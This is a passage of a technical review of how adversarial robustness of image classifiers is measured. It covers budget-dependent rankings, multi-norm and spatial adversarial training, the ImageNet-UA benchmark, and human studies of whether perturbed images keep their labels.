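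The low L2 scores also contradict a prediction based on linear classifiers. For a linear classifier with random weights on ImageNet, the L-infinity budget would be harder than the L2 budget. L-infinity training may explain the difference. It pushes a network to reduce the sum of the absolute values of its gradient entries, which the network can do by relying on fewer pixel values. The L2 budget is harder for a linear classifier that concentrates its weight on a few pixel values.

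### Rankings that depend on the budget

Robustness curves can cross, so the more robust of two classifiers at one budget may be the less robust at another. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) proves that two curves can cross arbitrarily many times. For any two finite lists of budgets with no budget in common, the paper constructs a dataset and two classifiers such that one classifier is more robust at every budget on the first list and the other is more robust at every budget on the second.

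In the experiments on real images, the networks' accuracy ranking also changes with the budget. The table gives the accuracy of five small CIFAR-10 networks under PGD at three L-infinity budgets. Margin training pushes the decision boundary away from the training images.

| Training | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40% | 1% | 0% |
| Adversarial | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Certified | 57% | 43% | 27% |
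| Margin and adversarial | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Margin for several norms | 46% | 26% | 9% |

The adversarially trained network is the best of the five at 1/255 and the worst of the four robust ones at 8/255, though only by a point. Testing only at 1/255 would favor adversarial training, while testing only at 4/255 would favor certified training. Risse and colleagues reviewed 22 robustness papers from three major conferences in 2019 and 2020 and found that 12 reported results for a single budget.

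Two classifiers' robust accuracy curves can cross under one norm but not under another, even if both classifiers are linear. Changing the norm stretches each linear classifier's curve horizontally by its own factor, which can remove a crossing or create one.

Scionis and colleagues ranked newer and larger networks by AutoAttack score at ten budgets for each norm and found many changes in rank. Under L2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five places. Under L-infinity, all ten ImageNet networks moved by at least two.

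These counts probably overstate the problem. The three highest ImageNet scores at 4/255 are 53.9%, 53.8% and 53.0%, so a different sample of 1,000 images could easily reorder them. Scores also bunch together near clean accuracy at tiny budgets and near zero at large ones, so a small change in accuracy at those budgets can move a network several places in the ranking.

Scionis and colleagues also found only one pair of networks whose L-infinity curves cross above the usual budget. They are Chen's ImageNet network, which scores 45.2% at 4/255, and one by Rodriguez-Munoz, which scores 53.9%. Most of the L-infinity reordering must therefore happen at smaller budgets, where networks with high clean accuracy have an advantage.

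A crossing under L2 is harder to dismiss. At a budget of 0.5, Maini's network scores 58.9% and an L-infinity-trained network scores 71.1%, a gap far too large to be sampling error. Beyond that budget the curves cross and Maini's network leads, which the usual test at 0.5 would not reveal.

When the standard test uses a single budget, researchers can also train networks to suit that budget. Risse and colleagues found that the robustness curves of two networks, one trained on MNIST and one on a similar dataset of clothing images, change slope at about the budget used in training. This could mean that training moved the decision boundary only just beyond that distance from many images. Such a network would do well in the standard test and much worse at a slightly larger budget. A score at the training budget alone doesn't show the change of slope.

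The dataset itself sets one limit on which budgets are a fair test. Risse and colleagues found that among 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, the closest two from different classes are 0.27 apart in L-infinity. Accuracy and robustness start to conflict at half this distance, 0.135 (about 34/255), although the paper puts the start at the full distance. The average of the two images is within 0.135 of both, and a classifier can give it only one label, so no classifier is robust on both images at that budget. The usual budget of 8/255 is far below 34/255. For a dataset of German traffic signs, the smallest distance is 0.07, so the conflict starts at about 9/255, just above the usual CIFAR-10 budget.

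### A ranking by area

Scionis and colleagues propose a score that doesn't require choosing a budget. They divide the area under a network's robustness curve by the area under the "defense frontier". They build the frontier from the largest fooling distance that any network in the pool achieves on each image.

The area under a curve equals the average fooling distance, because each image adds 1/N to the curve's height from zero up to its own fooling distance. For example, if network A has distances of 0, 0.01, 0.04 and 0.10 on four images, and network B has 0.02, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.03, their averages are 0.0375 and 0.025. The best distance for each image is the larger of the two, which gives 0.02, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.10, with an average of 0.045. Each network's score is its own average divided by 0.045, so A scores 83% and B scores 56%. B is still more accurate at a budget of 0.015, where it classifies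 all four images correctly while A classifies only two.

Ranking networks by area can give a very different order from ranking them at the usual single budget. Under L2, Jiang's L1-trained network is 14th of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks at a budget of 0.5 but third by area, and Maini's is 16th but seventh by area. Under L-infinity, a network by Gowal scores 66.5% at 8/255, slightly below Cui's 67.8%, but leads by area with 87.7% to Cui's 83.8%. Gowal's network is in the bottom half of the CIFAR-10 list under every other norm.

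The scores depend on which networks are in the pool. If the pool included a third network with distances of 0, 0, 0 and 0.50, the frontier's average would rise to 0.145, and the scores of A and B would fall to 26% and 17% although neither network had changed. The pool doesn't affect which of two networks scores higher, because both areas are divided by the same number. Scionis and colleagues have released a fixed pool so that later results share the same frontier.

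The area doesn't avoid the choice of budget either, because it gives equal weight to every step in ε until every network in the pool misclassifies every image. A few images with very large distances can decide the ranking, as the image with a distance of 0.10 does for network A. These distances may also be well beyond any budget that matters to a user. The average fooling distances for rotations and translations have the same drawback.

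### Training against several norms

If an attacker can choose among the perturbation types, a network needs to withstand all of them. Tramèr and Boneh trained networks for this in two ways. The "max" strategy runs an attack of each type on every training image and trains on the result with the highest loss. The "avg" strategy trains on all the results. The table gives the accuracy of their MNIST networks on 1,000 test images, with the results of several attacks combined for each image.

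| Training | L-infinity, 0.3 | L1, 10 | L2, 2 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 91.1% | 12.1% | 11.3% | 6.8% |
| L1 | 0.0% | 78.5% | 50.6% | 0.0% |
| L2 | 0.4% | 68.0% | 71.8% | 0.4% |
| All three, avg | 76.7% | 53.9% | 58.3% | 49.9% |
| All three, max | 71.7% | 62.6% | 56.0% | 52.4% |

A single network that matched the best specialist under each norm could reach a union accuracy of up to 71.8%. The best network's union accuracy is 19 points lower.

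Masked gradients account for part of the shortfall. Most pixels in an MNIST image are completely black, and the L-infinity-trained network learns to ignore pixel values below a threshold. An L-infinity attack can't raise a black pixel above the threshold, but an L1 or L2 attack can, because it may put much of its budget into one pixel. However, the network's output doesn't change until the pixel crosses the threshold, so the gradient below it is zero and gives PGD no direction in which to change the pixel. The networks trained against all three norms also learned to ignore low pixel values. They withstood the gradient attacks used in training but failed against attacks that don't use gradients.

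The CIFAR-10 results were better. With budgets of 4/255 for L-infinity and about 7.8 for L1, the networks trained against a single norm scored 71.0% and 66.2%, respectively, under that norm. The "max" network had a union accuracy of 61.1%, about five points below the best possible 66.2%. Training against L1 alone gave a union accuracy of 53.1%, while training against L-infinity alone gave only 16.4%.

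Maini and colleagues argue that the "max" and "avg" strategies search too narrowly because each attack stays within its own norm. At every iteration, their attack tries one step for each norm, moves each result back into that norm's ball and continues from the one with the highest loss, so it can switch norms between iterations. They tested CIFAR-10 networks at budgets of 0.03 for L-infinity, 0.5 for L2 and 12 for L1.

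| Training | Clean | L-infinity | L2 | L1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 83.3% | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
| L2 | 90.2% | 28.3% | 61.6% | 46.6% | 27.5% |
| Max | 81.0% | 44.9% | 61.7% | 39.4% | 34.9% |
| Avg | 84.6% | 42.5% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 40.6% |
| Switching norms | 81.1% | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% |

Switching norms raised union accuracy by 6.4 points over the next best method, and its L-infinity accuracy was only 2.7 points below that of the model trained against L-infinity perturbations alone. On MNIST, its union accuracy was 58.4%, compared with 42.1% for "max". It was also less sensitive to training settings. About 40% of the settings tried on MNIST gave more than 50% union accuracy, whereas only 10% of the "max" runs exceeded 40%.

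The 47.0% is probably too high. Scionis and colleagues measured 35.5% under L-infinity for a network from the same paper, at 8/255, which is only slightly larger than 0.03. They don't say which of the paper's networks they used. If it is the one in the last row, its union accuracy is at most 35.5%, and the older attacks missed many adversarial examples. The L1 and L2 scores are also lower, by about 12 and five points. The ranking of the training methods may hold under better attacks, but one retested network isn't enough to tell.

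### L-infinity together with rotations and translations

Engstrom and colleagues found that L-infinity training gives CIFAR-10 networks no reliable protection against rotations and translations. Tramèr and Boneh repeated the comparison, then trained networks against both kinds of perturbation. They also used rotations of up to 30 degrees and translations of up to 3 pixels, and tested every setting on a grid. Their L-infinity budget for CIFAR-10 was 4/255, half the usual one, so their scores look high compared with RobustBench's.

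| CIFAR-10 training | Clean | L-infinity, 4/255 | Rotation and shift | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.7% | 0.0% | 5.9% | 0.0% |
| L-infinity | 92.0% | 71.0% | 8.9% | 8.7% |
| Rotation and shift | 94.9% | 0.0% | 82.5% | 0.0% |
| Both, avg | 93.6% | 67.8% | 78.2% | 65.2% |
| Both, max | 93.1% | 69.6% | 75.2% | 65.7% |

A network trained on only one kind of perturbation fails almost completely against the other, but a network trained on both is only a few points less accurate on each than the network trained on that kind alone. The best union accuracy is 5.3 points below the 71.0% possible without conflict. On MNIST, with an L-infinity budget of 0.3, the best union accuracy is 83.8%, compared with a possible 91.4%. The conflict that Tramèr and Boneh proved for artificial data is therefore mild in real images, at least at these budgets.

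Failures under the two kinds of perturbation also tend to occur on the same images. Out of every 1,000 test images, the "max" network withstands both kinds on 657, only L-infinity on 39, only rotations and shifts on 95, and neither on 209. If the failures were independent among the images it classifies correctly without perturbation, it would withstand both on only about 562. Some images are easier to classify robustly, whatever the perturbation. The CIFAR-10 classifier that Rowe and colleagues trained on combined attacks shows the same pattern.

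The "avg" network could have achieved higher average accuracy by learning a crude rule. Rotated and shifted images have black borders, so a program could send images with such borders to the spatial specialist and all others to the L-infinity specialist. Its average accuracy over the two kinds of perturbation would be about 77%, compared with 73% for the "avg" network. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that the network's failure to learn this rule may point to a limit of adversarial training. The rule would be a poor defence in practice, since an attacker could fill the borders with something else.

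Union accuracy assumes that the attacker uses one kind of perturbation per image. Tramèr and Boneh also tested an attacker who splits the budget, for instance by combining half the rotation and shift range with half the L-infinity budget. That combination lowered the "max" network's accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST. Splitting the budget between L-infinity and L1 on CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy much less, from 61.1% to 58.0%. Both results agree with Tramèr and Boneh's proofs for linear classifiers.

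A different approach builds symmetry into the network. *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* (2025) combines standard convolutions with ones that respond predictably to rotated or rescaled images. It reports that this improves robustness to small adversarial perturbations even without adversarial training, and that running the two kinds of convolution in parallel works best. If the improvement persists under strong attacks, spatial and norm robustness needn't conflict in every design. However, many defences without adversarial training looked robust at first and later failed, so the result needs independent tests.

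### Attacks that training did not anticipate

A defender may not know which perturbations to train for. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-UA, a benchmark that tests networks on attacks left out of training. Its six attacks are L1 perturbations, smooth warping of the image ("elastic"), changes to its compressed JPEG form, and artificial fog, snow and striped noise. Each attack optimises its perturbation against the network. The snow attack, for example, adjusts the brightness and direction of the flakes.

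Six attacks with six different units need a common scale. For each attack, Kang and colleagues test a network at six sizes and add up the accuracies. They divide this by the sum of the best accuracies that adversarial training against the same attack achieved:

$$\text{score} = 100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\text{accuracy at size }\varepsilon_k}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\text{best accuracy from training on this attack at }\varepsilon_k}$$

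A score of 100 means that the network does as well as a set of specialists. Under L-infinity, the specialists' accuracies at the six perturbation sizes add up to 362.8, so a network that scores 82.6 has accuracies totaling about 300. Using six sizes matters because results at a single size can be misleading. For example, one L2-trained network seemed to withstand small elastic warps well but failed on large ones.

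They trained 48 networks on a 100-class version of ImageNet. The table shows some of them, with budgets on the 0-to-1 pixel scale.

| Training | Clean | Score under L-infinity | Mean score on the six attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| L-infinity, 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| L-infinity, 8/255 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| L-infinity, 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| L-infinity, 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
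| L2, 9.4 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| L-infinity 16/255 and L2 18.8 | 68.4% | 81.5 | 50.9 |

Norm training transfers to other attacks, since even the weakest robust network in the table scores more than twice as high as the ordinary one. But when the training budget rises from 8/255 to 16/255, the L-infinity score rises while the mean on the other attacks falls. At 32/255 the mean falls further, and the L-infinity score also drops by a point. A developer who looked only at the L-infinity score would choose 16/255 over 4/255 and get a network that does worse on the six attacks and on unmodified images.

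L2 training transferred better than L-infinity training at 8/255. Its accuracy was three points lower both on clean images and under L-infinity attack, but 8.5 points higher on the six attacks. Some of that gain may come from the L1 attack, which is closely related to L2. Training against both norms took twice the computation and raised the mean by only 0.2 points.

None of the six attacks is a rotation or a plain translation, but elastic warping comes closest. A network trained jointly on L-infinity and elastic attacks scored 68 against the former and 63 against the latter, while networks trained on only one of the two, at the same perturbation sizes, scored 72 and 68. These losses of four and five points are similar to those Tramèr and Boneh found, although joint training with larger budgets gave erratic results.

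The attacks in ImageNet-UA always target one randomly chosen wrong label. This is harder than causing any error, so ImageNet-UA is a more lenient test than AutoAttack, and accuracies from the two shouldn't be compared.

Some training methods improve robustness without using adversarial attacks. AugMix, which mixes random alterations of each training image, raised a standard network's mean score from 13.2 to 23.2 and slightly improved its clean accuracy. The higher score is still less than half of what L2 training achieved.

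### One setting, full curves or unions

The main argument for a fixed setting is that results from different years are comparable only if everyone uses the same norm and budget. A leaderboard also needs one number to sort by. When two classifiers' accuracy curves cross, no ranking holds at every budget, and a score based on the area under each curve hides this. A fixed setting is also enough for someone who knows which budget matters in their application.

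The computation required used to be a second argument against measuring a full curve, but it has become weak. Scionis and colleagues obtained a whole L-infinity curve with 4,000 queries per image, while on the most robust networks AutoAttack needed more than 6,000 for a single point. At the usual budget, their robust accuracy estimates were at most 1.5 points higher than AutoAttack's.

Curves computed with few queries may be enough to reject weak candidates early. The L-infinity curve of Maini's network after 4,000 queries lies entirely below that of Gowal's after 12,000, and further queries can only lower it, so Maini's network would also rank lower after 12,000 queries of the same attack. A better attack might lower Gowal's curve too, so the true order isn't strictly settled, but the gap is about 30 points at 8/255.

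Testing rotations and translations adds little computation to an evaluation. The grid of Engstrom and colleagues takes 775 classifier runs per image, about a fifth as many as the curve that needs the fewest. Leaving this test out can hide a near-total failure. For example, Tramèr and Boneh's classifier trained only against L-infinity perturbations scores 71.0% on the L-infinity test but 8.9% on rotations and translations.

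Union accuracy is the right measure against an attacker who can pick the perturbation type, but it depends on which perturbation sets the evaluator includes and how large they are. The result depends mostly on the hardest set. The 47.0% union accuracy that Maini and colleagues report is one percentage point below the same network's L-infinity score, so it contains almost no information about accuracy under L1 and L2 perturbations. With a smaller L-infinity budget, the other two norms would matter more.

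Researchers could avoid most of these choices by publishing, for each image, the size of the smallest perturbation that fools the classifier under each norm and the rotations and translations in the grid that cause an error. Anyone could then compute robust accuracy at any budget, and union accuracy for any selection of perturbation sets, without running another attack. Measuring accuracy under combined perturbations, such as a rotation with L-infinity noise on top, would still require a separate attack.

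## Whether people still see the same label

Robust accuracy is measured against the original image's label, which is valid only if a person would still give the perturbed image that label. Studies that test this with people mostly use MNIST and CIFAR-10, and their results depend heavily on the dataset and the maximum perturbation size allowed.

### Where the standard budgets come from

*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) recounts that early work chose the L-infinity norm because digital devices store pixel values in discrete steps and so can't register a change smaller than a step. The paper calls this choice reasonable but arbitrary, since people also react to how many pixels change. The argument also doesn't justify a budget of 8/255, because that is eight steps.

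Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, judges a norm by how reliably images that are close under it share a label. Two of his MNIST digits, a 7 and a 9, are 3.21 apart in L2 but 0.996 apart in L-infinity, almost the full range of a pixel. An image halfway between them is about 1.6 from each in L2, so no classifier can be robust on both digits at the L2 budget of 2 that Tramèr and Boneh used for MNIST. At the usual L-infinity budget of 0.3, no image is within the budget of both digits.

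Most papers give no such reasons. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 32 papers, 27 of which used pixel norms in attacks. About a fifth of the 27 assumed without evidence that norms match human perception, half followed earlier papers, and the rest gave no justification.

### Digits that change within the budget

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for small perturbations that change what people see. Their program for L-infinity works without a classifier:

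1. Take a test digit and choose a different digit as the target, for example a 7 or a 4 for a 1.
2. Rotate, shift, shear and resize the training images of the target digit, and find the version closest to the test image.
3. Move the test image towards that version as far as the budget allows.

The researchers ran this on 100 random test images at each budget. One of them also altered 50 images by hand in an editor that enforced the budget. Forty people then each labelled 100 digits, half of which were unmodified. A perturbation counted as successful if at least 70% of the labellers chose the same new digit.

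| L-infinity budget | Made by | Images that people relabelled |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% |
| 0.3 | Program | 21% |
| 0.3 | Hand | 26% |
| 0.4 | Program | 37% |
| 0.4 | Hand | 88% |

The labellers gave 98 of the 100 unmodified digits a unanimous label, so careless labelling can't explain these results. The percentages are lower bounds, because a better search might change more digits. The jump from 37% to 88% at a budget of 0.4 shows how many changes the program missed.

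If people relabel 21% of images under perturbations of size 0.3, a classifier that always agreed with them would have a robust accuracy of at most 79%. One MNIST classifier has a proven robust accuracy of at least 93.32% at the same size, so it must keep the original label on at least 14% of all images after people have changed theirs. The 14% figure has a sampling error of about eight percentage points because the human study used only 100 images.

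Tramèr and colleagues observed this in a classifier with a certified accuracy of 87% at 0.4. On the program's 100 images at that budget, the classifier gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the 50 hand-made images, it agreed with people 12% of the time, about as often as random guessing among ten digits would. The proof is correct, but it guarantees that the classifier will keep its label under some changes that alter the digit people see.

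Adversarial training made networks less likely to match people's new labels. On the images that people relabelled at a perturbation budget of 0.3, an undefended network predicted the new label 33% of the time, while a network adversarially trained at 0.3 never did. There were only about 20 such images, but networks trained at other budgets, even those below 0.1, also did worse than the undefended network.

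*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) describes a simple classifier that rounds every pixel to black or white at a threshold of 0.5 before classifying the image. The rounding makes the classifier very robust under L-infinity because it removes most small changes. But it also removes a grey stroke with brightness 0.4 on a black background, even if a person would see that the stroke turns a 1 into a 4.

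Such a classifier can still score well on the test set because MNIST contains only centred, cleanly drawn digits. Tramèr and colleagues illustrate this with artificial data. One feature, x₁, is +0.5 or −0.5, and its sign is the true label. Another, x₂, is +1 or −1 and matches the label in nearly all of the dataset. A classifier that uses only x₂ is almost perfectly robust at a budget of 0.99, since no allowed perturbation can change the sign of x₂. However, a perturbation slightly larger than 0.5 can change the sign of x₁, and with it the true label, without changing the classifier's answer. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that the number of bright pixels is a feature like x₂ in MNIST, because it helps to predict an 8.

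Adding rotations and shifts to adversarial training made the networks' labels match human labels more often, but the labels from those trained with large perturbation budgets still matched less often than the undefended network's did.

### Norm distance and perceived similarity

In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) ask whether closeness in a norm is necessary or sufficient for two images to look alike. Harmless rotations and shifts show that it isn't necessary. To test whether it is sufficient, they recruited 399 people and ran a separate study for each of three norms: L0 (the number of changed pixels), L2 and L-infinity.

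Each participant labelled 25 images from one of three groups: unmodified images, images from an ordinary attack on a network, or images altered to mislead people as well as the network. Nobody compared an image with its original, so a difference between the groups' labels would show that the perturbation had changed what people saw. In the L0 study, changing about 4% of the pixels in MNIST digits reduced people's accuracy to 3%. Tramèr and colleagues cite the same work as showing that L-infinity perturbations of 25/255 can reliably fool people on CIFAR-10. That is about three times the usual budget of 8/255, so it doesn't show that the usual budget is too large.

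Sharif and colleagues add that ordinary attacks may still produce images that look unchanged, because they aren't designed to mislead people. But robust accuracy covers every perturbation in the set, including those designed to mislead people.

Sen and colleagues tested whether people notice any difference at all, which is a stricter condition than seeing the same label. Participants started with a photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat and increased a perturbation until they could just see it. The analysis used 42 participants who passed attention checks. If people judged differences by a norm, every just-noticeable perturbation of a given photograph would have the same size in that norm.

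People can notice one perturbation more easily than another of the same size. In one test, the perturbation changed 288 red values in the cat photograph by the same amount. The median participant noticed it at 62 levels when the values were scattered at random, but at 37 when they were around the eyes. Perturbations that change the same number of values by the same amount have the same size under any norm, so no norm can explain the difference. The number of changed pixels also matters. A change to a rectangle of 8 by 12 pixels became noticeable at 35 levels, and a change to a square of 101 by 101 pixels at 12.

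A perturbation of the macaw image in a direction found by PGD became noticeable at an L2 size of about 4.1, while one that changed every pixel value equally became noticeable at about 17. The usual ImageNet budget is 3.0, though for slightly smaller images. Of the measures tested, the 3-norm, which sums the cubes of the changes, fitted people's responses best, but still not well. Earth mover's distance, structural similarity and distances between network features also failed to match the responses.

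These results show that norms poorly predict how visible a perturbation is. The standard budgets may still be valid, because people can notice that a photograph has changed and still see a cat.

### CIFAR-10 at the usual budget

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tested whether the original labels still fit images perturbed at 8/255. AutoAttack fooled their best classifier, which had a robust accuracy of 73.71%, on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team labelled the attacked versions of these images and rated their confidence as low or high, then did the same for the originals. GPT-4 also labelled the attacked versions.

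The three people labelled about 64% of the attacked images correctly on average, and GPT-4 labelled 44% correctly. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. The rest were "invalid", meaning they no longer clearly showed the labelled object.

| Attacked image | Number | Share of test set |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier right | 7,371 | 73.7% |
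| Classifier wrong, image valid | 1,902 | 19.0% |
| Classifier wrong, image invalid | 727 | 7.3% |

For 39% of the invalid images, most of the people chose the same wrong label as the classifier. The attack had added features of another animal or object to these images, so a horse might look like a dog. The other invalid images did not clearly show any animal or object.

Bartoldson and colleagues infer that human performance levels off at about 90%. They assume that people would correctly label all 7,371 images that the classifier got right, and add the average number that people got right among the rest. The total is 90.46%. If people would mislabel some of those 7,371 images, the true figure is lower.

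The paper attributes the remaining 10% or so to invalid images, but that figure seems too high. It counts 7.3% of the test set as invalid, and people also made mistakes on the originals. Their accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked versions than on the originals. If this means 25 percentage points, the attack accounts for about 6.6 points of the 9.5-point shortfall, and people would have made the other errors anyway. They also labelled the originals second, when they might have remembered some of the images.

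The attack searched for perturbations that fool one network, so 90.46% is not the robust accuracy of human vision. A search aimed at people could find more perturbations that fool them. The ceiling is also a rough estimate, because there were only three raters, all from the research team.

A second estimate comes from extrapolating the performance of many networks to unlimited computation and perfect synthetic training data. It also gives about 90%, which Bartoldson and colleagues treat as support for the human result. But another of their fitted formulas gives a minimum loss of 0.52 instead of 0.48, or about 87% accuracy by their conversion, so the close agreement may be partly luck.

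They suggest removing the invalid images from the benchmark, which raises their classifier's robust accuracy to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%. However, which images are invalid depends on the network under attack. An attack on a different network might leave some of the 727 images recognisable and make others unrecognisable, so one fixed list wouldn't be fair to every classifier. They also call for attacks that produce only valid images, which would avoid this problem but require a way to check validity automatically.

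Invalid images may become more common as classifiers improve. Bartoldson and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Gaziv and others in which images made by attacking robust networks fooled people more easily than images made by attacking ordinary ones. The record robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is still about 15 points below the estimated ceiling, so most remaining failures are probably classifier errors rather than invalid images.

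The results also show that distances between images in a dataset can't justify a perturbation budget. Risse and colleagues measured a distance of 0.27 between CIFAR-10 classes, far above 8/255, yet people saw the wrong object in some images perturbed by only 8/255. This can happen because the nearest image that people would label differently may not be in the dataset.

### Rotations and translations

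No study seems to have asked people to label images across the usual range of rotations (up to 30 degrees) and shifts (up to 10%). The limits therefore appear to be based on Engstrom and colleagues' judgement that such images keep their labels.

That judgement is plausible for most images. A 6 becomes a 9 only after a half turn, far outside the range. Smaller rotations might confuse people about digits that are already ambiguous, and Goodfellow notes that many MNIST 1s look like 7s. In photographs, the greater danger is that an object near the edge loses the part that identifies it. A 30-degree rotation cuts off about 15% of a square image at the corners, and a shift of 3 pixels both horizontally and vertically removes about 18% of a CIFAR-10 image.

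The existing human evidence is indirect. To build their altered digits, Tramèr and colleagues assumed that MNIST digits keep their labels under rotations of up to 20 degrees and shifts of up to 6 pixels, twice the usual shift. They say they checked this with people and discarded the exceptions, but don't report how many there were. In *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (2018), 93 participants saw an ImageNet-style photograph and a warped version side by side for two seconds, and chose the warped one as more realistic in 47% of trials. Perfectly realistic images would be chosen 50% of the time. But the experiment measured realism rather than labels, and the warps were much subtler than a 30-degree rotation.

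Classifier scores can't show whether people still see the same label, because a network can learn to keep a label after people would have changed it, as the L-infinity results show. The best MNIST network of Engstrom and colleagues labelled 97.88% of digits correctly at every setting on the grid, but this doesn't establish that almost all digits keep their identity to people.

### Measuring direction as well as size

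A perfect distance measure to replace norms would always place images with the same label closer together than images with different labels. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building such a measure is as hard as building a perfect classifier, because a program with the measure could store one image of each class and give any new image the label of the nearest stored one.

Muthukumar and colleagues propose an approximation called projected displacement, which measures how far a perturbation moves an image towards other classes. For an image x, an "unsafe direction" u points from x to a training image with a different label. The threat of a perturbation δ is

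$$\text{threat}(x,\delta)=\max_u \frac{\max(\langle\delta,u\rangle,\,0)}{g(x,u)}$$

Here ⟨δ, u⟩ is the distance that δ moves the image along u, and g(x, u) estimates how far the image can move in that direction before its true label changes. By default, g is half the distance to the training image. For example, if that image is 10 units away, g is 5. A perturbation of length 4 straight towards it has a threat of 0.8, one at 60 degrees to that direction has 0.4, and one at right angles or directly away has 0. The final score is the maximum over up to 50 representative training images from each of the other classes.

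In one example, four changes to an ImageNet photograph of a rose hip all have an L-infinity size of 240/255. Their threat is 0.38 for a change in colour saturation, 0.82 for noise, 1.30 for motion blur, and 3.16 for a change that turns the picture into another class. The ranking is sensible, but a threshold of 1 would exclude the blurred photograph, in which the rose hip is still recognisable.

If the unsafe directions and distances were known exactly, every perturbation that changes the true label would have a threat of at least 1. The practical version doesn't guarantee this, because its representative images may not cover every unsafe direction. It also infers safety from training labels rather than from people's judgments of the changed images. Muthukumar and colleagues treat rotations and translations as already known to be safe, so their proposal can't be used to test the 30-degree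 limit.

### How many images a network accepts

Salvatore and colleagues look at the mismatch from the network's side. They consider all the images to which a network assigns a class with more than 90% confidence, and estimate how many dimensions this set has. Their main measure, the participation ratio, uses the variances λⱼ of the sampled images along independent directions:

$$\frac{\left(\sum_j\lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}$$

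If the images vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 10. It was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, and about 10 for the photographs of a class in the dataset. If the images a network assigns to a class are spread over nearly the whole space, any photograph is likely to be close to one that the network assigns to the wrong class. In tests of 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional sets had higher robust accuracy. This correlation doesn't show that reducing the dimension would make a network robust.

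The human side of the comparison is an inference, because the figure of 10 describes photographs in a dataset rather than everything people would recognise. A cat photograph with slight noise in any of its 3,072 pixel values still looks like a cat, so the set of images people recognise as cats must extend at least a little in every direction. Such small variations barely affect the participation ratio. The network's samples, however, start as random noise, which already varies in every direction. Their high ratio therefore mainly shows that noise needs little change before the network confidently classifies it as a cat, while a person would still see noise.

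Their theoretical example explains the direction of the effect better than its size. It replaces the network's set with a random ellipsoid and measures how far that ellipsoid is from a random image. Raising the ellipsoid's dimension from low to full reduces the typical L2 distance from about 22 to about 7, which is still 14 times the usual CIFAR-10 perturbation limit.

### Small budgets as a minimum requirement

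Most of these criticisms don't refute Carlini and colleagues' defence of norms, because a minimum test needn't include every harmless change. A classifier that changes its answer when a person sees no relevant difference has a fault, however it handles rotations or blur. Jacobsen and colleagues, who criticise norm robustness, still call it a useful benchmark task, and Muthukumar and colleagues call norms a natural starting point.

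This defence works only if nearly all perturbations within the budget preserve the label. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, that seems to be true for roughly nine images in ten, which is enough to compare current classifiers but not to expect 100% robust accuracy. At 0.3 on MNIST, it is false for at least a fifth of images, so classifiers get the highest scores there partly by ignoring changes that alter the label. No comparable count exists for the usual ImageNet budgets.

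Testing within a budget that preserves every label does not measure how well a classifier recognises larger changes that alter the label. The MNIST networks trained at budgets below 0.1 became worse at recognising such changes. Detecting this fault requires a second test with perturbations that change the label, and people have to supply the new labels.
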